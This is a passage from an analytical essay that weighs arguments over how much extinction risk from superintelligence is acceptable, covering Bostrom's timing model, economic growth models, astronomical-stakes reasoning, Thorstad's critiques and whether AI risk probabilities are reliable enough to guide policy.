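Bostrom's allowance for caution is also mild. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, but the preferences he assumes would lead a person to accept that gamble if the chance of success were just 60%. He takes this level of caution from health economics research on choices about ordinary lifespans. If someone wanted a 90% chance of success before taking the gamble, the same type of formula would put the highest risk they would accept in the simplest model at about 42% instead of 97%, even with no discounting.

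### Why hurry and then pause?

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers have to study weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not released it, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

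At those rates, nearly half of the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years, so a 50% risk falls to 26%. Another year would remove only 1.3 points, too little to make up for the ordinary deaths during that year. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

This is why Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In another scenario, superintelligence is five years away and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 50%, the best policy in the model would be to skip all five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

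That advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has observed. A pause of 1.3 years also requires rivals to pause or to be that far behind, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead. He worries that governments could make things worse by imposing a pause too early or exempting military projects, or that a pause could become permanent. Computing power could also build up during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. One critic rightly replied that these mostly describe failed pauses, but Bostrom's own short pause could fail in the same ways. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

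### Growth and longer lives

Bostrom counts years of life, but AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction those gains would justify. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained.

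Jones starts with a year of life being worth about six years of consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and takes away 1% of expected life. It is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than 10% ÷ 1%, or ten years of consumption. People value their lives more as they get richer, so eventually they should stop. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value:

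| Fall in the value of an extra dollar when consumption rises 1% | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2% | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3% | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

A choice that seems technical changes the acceptable risk from one in three to one in 50. If the annual risk is above about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6), society shouldn't use AI at all in any of these cases.

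The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI carries a single risk at the start and then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, while people die at a rate of 1% a year and discount the future at another 1%. The highest acceptable risk is then about 36% in the first row's case and about 5% in the second's. If AI also halves the death rate, these limits rise to about 59% and 29%.

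In the second case, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%, because people who are already well off gain little from more consumption. In the model, extra years of life don't lose value this way. So an economist who doubts that any amount of growth is worth a 5% risk of extinction could still accept a risk several times higher for better medicine.

Jones's simplest model leaves out the possible benefit of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added it and, after correcting an error in the code, found some cases in which pausing is best.

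### How much would success bring, and how soon?

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the 1,400 years seemed arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and said he made it to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and other deaths unrelated to ageing.

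Without discounting, however, even a small chance of such a long life can decide the answer. This resembles Weitzman's problem in reverse, with an unlikely but enormous benefit instead of a loss. Suppose success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise brings 60. The average is 194 years, and the limit is still 79%. With a 3% discount rate, the limit drops to about 19%.

Rejuvenation might also take decades to reach most people. Bostrom points out that new medicines have to go through long trials and then spread around the world, but he uses this only to argue that weaker AI systems won't lower death rates quickly. If treatments took 20 years to arrive after a successful launch, the 44% limit would fall to about 21%.

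Some readers feared that failure could leave people in permanent servitude to AI or to whoever controls it, which many would consider worse than dying. The model leaves this out because it treats death as the worst outcome. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so his limits on the risk of death would permit an even higher chance of building such a superintelligence.

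### Now, later or never

Bostrom's 97% limit makes launching now look better than it should because it compares it only with never launching. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives people an average of 700 more years, compared with 40 if there is never a launch. Waiting ten years gives them about 909, even though more than a fifth of them would die during the wait. Bostrom's own timing model therefore shows that a launch can be within the 97% limit and still be a serious mistake.

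Other critics objected to the 40 years because medicine could improve a lot without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI tools. If it raised the 40 years to 100, the limit with a 3% discount rate would fall from 44% to 23%. Some people also suggested cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

Bostrom agreed that progress on either preservation or longevity would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks current preservation methods may already work, but hardly anyone signs up. Longevity research has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

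The paper considers a steep fall in death rates before launch. If people were already dying at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds when the system had been built but not launched, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a fall is, as one reader complained. This gap is significant because most of the argument for hurrying depends on the deaths that only superintelligence could prevent.

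### What if people want humanity to survive?

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction is then as bad as eight billion early deaths, but no worse. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic, compared this to planning for someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. The comparison is unfair to people who hold the view, since the view gives everyone alive equal weight. One defender pointed out that a pause could deprive billions of living people, including the critics' own parents, of the cures they need.

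Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the view correct, or the one he would endorse overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", where competing moral theories each get some votes. Habryka wasn't satisfied, because the paper states without qualification that surgery is the right analogy. He has a point, since a reader who sees only the analogy or the 97% wouldn't know that the argument gives no weight to anyone born later.

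People alive today may want humanity to go on, whether or not future people matter in their own right. Jan Kulveit objected that many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that QALYs don't capture those wishes. Bostrom answered that although caring about one's children favours waiting, caring about one's elderly parents favours hurrying. He set aside the wish for humanity to survive, leaving it for a possible later analysis.

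Even a modest wish to help future generations can change the result. One reader rebuilt the undiscounted timing model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for this purpose. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The same reader found an apparent misprint in the paper, which gives a best delay of 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year. The figure should be about 31.4 years.

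In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already looked at timing from the standpoint of humanity's survival. This kind of model leaves out ordinary deaths during the wait. The drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, it is best to wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 29 years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble, and warned that it would be rational for selfish developers to accept more.

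### Who gets the extra years?

An average life expectancy of 1,400 years could be shared very unequally. One critic imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity got it, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the acceptable risk 77%, although nine people in ten would face the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others but doesn't address this question in the paper.

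In Bostrom's analysis, someone who expects to die in ten years has more reason to gamble than someone who expects to live another 60. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is about 76% for the first person and 34% for the second. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worse off strengthens the case for one. This assumes that they would have access to a cure for ageing. Poor people have the most to gain from such a cure but may also be the last to receive it.

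Bostrom also mentions in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that, on this reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would score exactly as well as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first plan monstrous, and the second is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody alive.

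Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. Both points are reasonable, but if the first is right, the 97% figure is of little use to a government deciding what to do.

### Who has agreed to the operation?

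In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike surgery, which a heart patient can refuse, a launch would expose everyone to the risk. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but he doesn't ask for unanimous agreement because that would amount to a ban.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He suspects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people might answer differently if they had a fatal illness or knew more about the treatment. Still, his guess points to an important difference between Bostrom's method and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The value of a statistical life is based, however imperfectly, on risks that people choose to take, whereas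 a count of life-years assumes that people want more years. As Häggström says, insisting on that assumption when people refuse the gamble is a kind of paternalism.

Bostrom answered a similar objection from Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. People can work out how a launch would affect various interests without settling who should decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it gives an AI company no authority to act on the result.

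Delay also raises a problem of consent, since people who die during a pause may never have agreed to wait. Häggström's majority rule applies only to a launch. This is reasonable because voters who regret a pause can end it the following year, whereas extinction is permanent. But ending the pause would come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime, so the dying have a claim to be heard in a vote on pausing too.

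## How much depends on people who do not yet exist?

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and finds that this can favour launching superintelligence soon. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### The argument from astronomical stakes

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war causes only about 1% more deaths, but Parfit thought it was many times worse, because survivors of the first war could have descendants for as long as people can live on Earth, and the second war prevents all of those lives.

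In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Preventing extinction still matters more than speed in this calculation, because galaxies last for billions of years. A short delay loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. At that rate, a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

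The argument works without other stars. In 2013 Bostrom considered a population of one billion that stays on Earth for a billion years. If each person lives to 100, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. A precaution that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million then saves, in expectation,

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

or ten billion, which is more than the 8.3 billion people alive today. Taken literally, the calculation would approve this precaution even if it killed nearly everyone, provided that enough people survived to repopulate the Earth. Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8.3 million people if we count only the living, would save ten trillion.

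Ord relies on the same premise in *The Precipice* but draws a milder conclusion. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing one. Readers can agree that this is too little without thinking that future people outweigh every present concern. But the arithmetic puts no limit on how much future people can outweigh present concerns, which is why Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to use it.

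### A year of life for $2.50

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, applied this reasoning to asteroids. He estimated that a $20 billion system to find and deflect the largest ones would save a year of life for about $2.50, assuming that it lowers the risk of extinction by one in two million and that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for another 1.6 million years. If humanity had only 1,000 years left, the same system would cost $4,000 per life-year, still well below the $19,000 median that Tengs and colleagues found for medical measures.

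In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) updated the estimate using the roughly $600 million that governments had actually spent looking for asteroids. The chance of a collision with one at least 10 km wide is about 1 in 1.5 million per century. Newberry assumed a 1% chance that such a collision would kill everyone and a 5% chance that early detection would prevent the damage. If humanity stays on Earth and 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the search cost about $18,000 per life saved. If people fill the Solar System and about 10²⁷ are still to come, the search saved around 500 million lives per dollar.

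The asteroids and telescopes are the same in both cases. Newberry also calculated the cost without any risk of extinction, counting only the deaths from smaller, more frequent asteroids, and got about $31,600 per life. Including a million years of future generations on Earth therefore makes little difference, while including the Solar System changes the result by a factor of ten trillion.

### Why a dangerous world has less to lose

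Much of the criticism of these calculations comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts that future people count as much as present ones and that expected value is the right guide, but argues that people who think the risk of extinction is very high have less reason to consider reducing it astronomically valuable.

The paper starts from a simple model of Ord's. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that every century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is

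(1 − *r*) × *v* + (1 − *r*)² × *v* + (1 − *r*)³ × *v* + … = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that a precaution removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it brings *v*, plus a future that is again worth *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, and these add up to *v* ÷ *r*. The precaution is therefore worth

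*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The gain from reducing the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 2%, removing a tenth of it adds 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same.

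If ten billion people live in each century, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives. But even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century, so very small reductions no longer outweigh everything else. Removing a millionth of the risk would save 10,000 lives.

Gowers's reduction was in percentage points, and the value of such a reduction is its size multiplied by *v* ÷ *r*. When the risk is 20%, his reduction of 0.1 points saves about 50 million lives. Counting every future generation then gives a result six times as large as counting only the living, rather than more than a million times as large. Here a higher risk makes each percentage point less valuable, because later disasters are more likely to undo the gain.

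More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing the risk, but they raise it least for people who think the risk is high. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 20% per century and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5 and about 50,000. If every century is worth the same, even a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at a 20% risk.

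### If the danger is short

The result is very different if the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a time of perils, and Ord's title refers to the same idea. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently. The table, from Thorstad's paper, shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

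| Risk per century after the danger ends | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the value in the larger figures comes from one term. If *S* is the value of a safe future, that term is

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *S*

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, *S* is 999 centuries, and the term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16. With 50 dangerous centuries, humanity has almost no chance of reaching safety, and reducing the risk a little now hardly helps. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy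 the time left.

A short danger also means that cutting the risk by a given fraction is again worth more when the risk is larger. If only this century is dangerous, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk. So the dispute is mainly about whether the danger will end soon and how safe people will be afterwards.

Ord hopes that humanity will acquire the wisdom to match its power, including patience and unity. Thorstad asks how this would make the world thousands of times safer. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, which might increase its efforts twentyfold but probably not more. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that as people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra consumption, so they spend more on safety. But he treats consumption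 as the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, and he assumes that societies spend their money wisely. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and a colony on Mars might not last long against an AI system that had already defeated everyone on Earth.

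In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, which is a large gap when the danger is AI. Carl Shulman, quoted on the EA Forum, expects the risk to fall close to zero within a few centuries, partly because AI systems that share human goals could stop those that don't. Such systems could also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

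This would require people to build such a system, give it power over every laboratory and army, and never lose control of it or misuse it. A police force that nobody can remove also sounds a lot like permanent disempowerment. Many people who fear AI most are pessimistic about aligning it, but they can still count on an aligned AI here without much inconsistency, because this part of the calculation concerns how safe humanity would be if it survived. Someone who thinks people will survive superintelligence only by aligning it should expect the survivors to have a powerful AI protecting them. They could put the chance of survival at 20% and still think that most survivors would be safe for a very long time.

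A simpler reply doesn't require confidence in any of these mechanisms. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries. If it does, the future is worth about a million centuries, and removing a tenth of today's risk is worth about 16,000 centuries. One per cent of that is still 160 centuries. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues along these lines in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that a sceptic can keep the expected value small only by being almost certain that humanity will never become very safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years.

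This is the best answer to the simple model, because uncertainty about the future doesn't average out to a moderate risk in every century. But the safety has to be permanent, because if one century in every hundred were as dangerous as this one, humanity could expect to last only a few hundred centuries, however safe the others were. A 1% chance of a world that never has another dangerous century is harder to justify than a 1% chance of a much safer world, which is easy to believe in.

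### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes some of the best-known estimates, including Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would save 100 million of the 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad objects that this reduction sounds small but treats the risk over a billion years as a single gamble. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about 1.8 in a million. That is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's figure for this century, and people alive today can't do much about risks hundreds of thousands of years from now.

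The objection works against someone who thinks the risk will stay constant. But suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years if it survives this century. Lowering this century's risk by one in a million then raises the chance of lasting that long by one in 100 million, which is Bostrom's figure. So this objection also depends on whether the danger is temporary.

The next alleged mistake is to ignore other dangers. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. If that risk is 2% per century and humanity would otherwise have a million years left with ten billion people, the programme costs 12.5 cents per life-year saved. But preventing a pandemic doesn't help people whom something else would have killed. If the total risk from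 all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per life-year. If, in addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250.

The lowest biological risk Millett and Snyder-Beattie used in the same model was 0.05% per century. With that estimate, the two corrections raise the cost from $5 to about $2,000 and then $10,000. Thorstad's table uses 0.5% instead, apparently by mistake, which makes the programme look too cheap and understates his case.

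The corrections matter more to a charitable donor than to a government. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so a donor might reasonably prefer them to a programme that saves one for $250. Many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so even $10,000 would be cheap by their standards.

Finally, Thorstad argues that many estimates confuse the number of people the world could support with the number who will be born. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and the average is well below two in most rich countries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a disaster. If 30 billion people are still to be born, Gowers's cut of 0.1 percentage points would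 save 30 million of them, which is a lot but not astronomical.

Spreading through space wouldn't remove the problem either. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending $1 million to save 10,000 healthy years of life now with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumed that survivors would then settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In Thorstad's version of the model, improving the odds of survival is better only if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they move on, that threshold drops to about 0.15%.

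Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether anybody had properly answered these arguments. In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that low birth rates would last, because groups that have more children should eventually make up more of the population. Thorstad had already pointed out that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. Greenblatt also expects some people to want to create vast numbers of digital minds, which wouldn't depend on human birth rates. This is a stronger reply to the population argument, but it complicates the case for preventing an AI takeover. If digital minds can have good lives, the AI systems that replaced humanity might have them too, so human extinction wouldn't necessarily mean a future without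 good lives.

Another participant, Trammell, thought that earlier work had already refuted Thorstad's main arguments. His chief example was asteroid monitoring, which can protect the distant future fairly predictably. Others answered that asteroids are a special case and that nobody can predict the effects of AI safety work as precisely. Thorstad has said that critics usually tell him their argument would still hold if their estimates lost a few zeros. He replies that it may hold after any one correction, but not after all of them together.

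### Does a person who is never born lose anything?

All of this assumes that it is good to create happy people. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom used in 2026, people who never existed because of extinction would lose nothing, since there would be nobody to suffer the loss.

Many people find the person-affecting view natural. Hardly anyone thinks that a couple who decide not to have a child have wronged the child. But almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. If we ruined the climate and the people of 2200 had hard lives that were still worth living, a better policy wouldn't have made their lives better, because they wouldn't have existed. The strictest form of the view therefore implies that we did them no wrong. Anyone who holds a person-affecting view but thinks we have obligations to those people has to explain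 why we owe future people good lives but have no reason to make sure there are any future people.

Bostrom discussed the view in 2003. If people alive today can expect only ordinary lifespans, he wrote, preventing extinction is very important, but in the same broad range as fighting poverty and disease. If they might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, they have to balance safety against speed. He works out the second case in detail in his 2026 paper.

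Extinction remains a serious concern even if one rejects the astronomical argument. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post by Gregory Lewis, estimates that if the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 had all died, they would have lost an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years. A world government willing to pay $100,000 to save a year of life could therefore spend almost $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

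*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) found that most people want to prevent human extinction but don't see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. So people's first answers may partly reflect what they happened to think about, rather than a settled belief that future lives don't count.

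### Discounting the future

At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving one life today counts as much as saving about 2.6 million lives in 500 years. If the population stays constant, the whole future counts as much as about 33 undiscounted years. Settling other galaxies adds almost nothing to this total, because reaching them would take millions of years.

Some reasons for discounting don't apply to human lives. An extra dollar will matter less to our descendants if they are richer than we are, but being rich doesn't make dying less bad. To discount lives at 3%, an analyst has to say that a death matters less simply because it happens later. Many philosophers reject this, since it means preventing one death today is better than preventing two million deaths in 500 years.

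A better reason to discount future lives is that they might never exist. A 20% risk of extinction per century reduces the expected value of later years in the same way as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. Thorstad suggests that people who resist the astronomical argument could rely on this instead of claiming that later lives matter less. But they need to be fairly sure of the extinction rate. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction in his work on climate change, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Stern's rate gives humanity an expected future of 1,000 years, and a rate ten times lower gives 10,000. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should expect 5,500 years, because the lower rate contributes far more to the average.

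### Pascal's mugger

Following expected value can lead to strange decisions when a probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. In a story known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the chance of this is only one in a quadrillion. The mugger then offers more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth, so handing it over has the higher expected value. However low a probability Pascal gives, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make up for it, unless Pascal lowers the probability as fast as the reward grows.

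In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a minute chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a modest benefit that is certain. Most people find this absurd, but it's hard to avoid. Trading a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times as good seems sensible, and so does making a similar trade again. After about 23,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is one in ten billion. Beckstead and his colleague Teruji Thomas use a sequence like this to show that anyone who prefers the original certain benefit to the final gamble must refuse at least one trade that makes the prize enormously better and barely lowers the chance of winning it.

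One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the threshold has to apply to a whole series of similar choices rather than to each choice separately. The chance of dying on a single short car journey is only about one in ten million, and someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt. There is no obvious rule for deciding which choices belong in the series.

Tarsney concluded, in a study quoted in the discussion under Mathers's post, that the case for putting the far future first may depend on "Pascalian" probabilities unless some plausible but uncertain claims about the world are true. This makes the reply to Thorstad harder to defend than it first appears. A 1% chance of lasting safety isn't Pascalian, but the probability soon becomes so when it is multiplied by a small chance that people settle the galaxy, another that the population keeps growing,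 and another that the precaution works.

The fanaticism objection has little force against someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and they would refuse without being offered an enormous reward for staying off it. The expected loss is 415 million lives even if we count only people alive today. A treaty that halved the risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, which is far larger than any probability a critic of fanaticism is likely to propose ignoring.

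But a precaution can be Pascalian even when the risk isn't. Suppose a project would cost $100 million and lower the 5% risk by one in ten billion. In expectation, it would save less than one person alive today, so at $10 million a life it would be worth less than $10 million. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, it would save a million people and be worth far more than it costs. The case for the project then depends entirely on multiplying a tiny change in probability by a huge number of lives, and would be no stronger because the risk is as high as 5%.

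A small contribution to a large effort is different. If a $100 billion programme would lower the risk by one percentage point, each $1,000 spent also accounts for one chance in ten billion. Someone who gives $1,000 is no more fanatical than a voter in a national election, because the programme has a realistic chance of making a difference. The mugging objection applies when even the whole programme would change the risk by only one in ten billion. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a benefit that small from no effect or from a slight increase in the danger.

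## Can policy rest on probabilities this uncertain?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued for a slow transition to advanced AI, object to governments using any of these probabilities to justify laws. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that forecasting extinction can be a worthwhile academic exercise and may help companies with their own decisions. An insurer can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases, and an astronomer can partly derive one from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction can do neither, and that nobody can check the forecasters' judgement.

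### No past cases and no theory

A car insurer has to choose which drivers to count as similar to a new customer, and that choice might change the estimated risk by 20%. For AI, the possible comparisons include the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is relevant to the main questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's estimates differed more than a thousandfold depending on the comparison, which supports their view.

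Even a large set of past cases may not make an estimate reliable. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, starts with a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to a death toll of the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a very slight downward curve would make the answer a thousand times lower.

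Asteroids are an exception because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often a very large one should hit. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects an AI system's abilities to the chance that it escapes control. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show how likely such an AI is to escape control.

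### Can anyone check the forecasters?

That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe people out by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

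They also don't think a good record on other questions would help. If someone with a good record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

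These numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, and luck outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck cancels out. A rough recalculation with the first rule gives about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. That would be a large but feasible tournament. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would still take about ten million questions on events rarer than that. Skill at judging other rare events also might not carry over to AI.

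Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. They add that a common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have reason to choose the higher end of their range. This last effect isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%, which is also the figure an expected-value calculation needs.

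### Justifying a restriction to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This argument doesn't depend on the details of scoring. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The restriction would hurt companies and researchers who benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

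Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* adds that nobody knows how to price a violation of this principle, so a cost-benefit analysis will probably leave it out. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost through restrictions either, and restrictions might increase the danger. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make it easier to supervise, but if thousands of applications rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all. A government that has counted on keeping a model secret may also have few other defences if somebody steals it.

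The argument about freedom is strongest against bans and licences. It is weaker against research funding, because governments often spend money on things that some taxpayers think pointless. But if people can reasonably reject a ban based on a guess that the risk is 10%, their neighbours can also reasonably object when a company exposes them to the danger based on a guess that the risk is negligible.

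In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a research organization with *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which sets out a broader position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organizations change. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, not just alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

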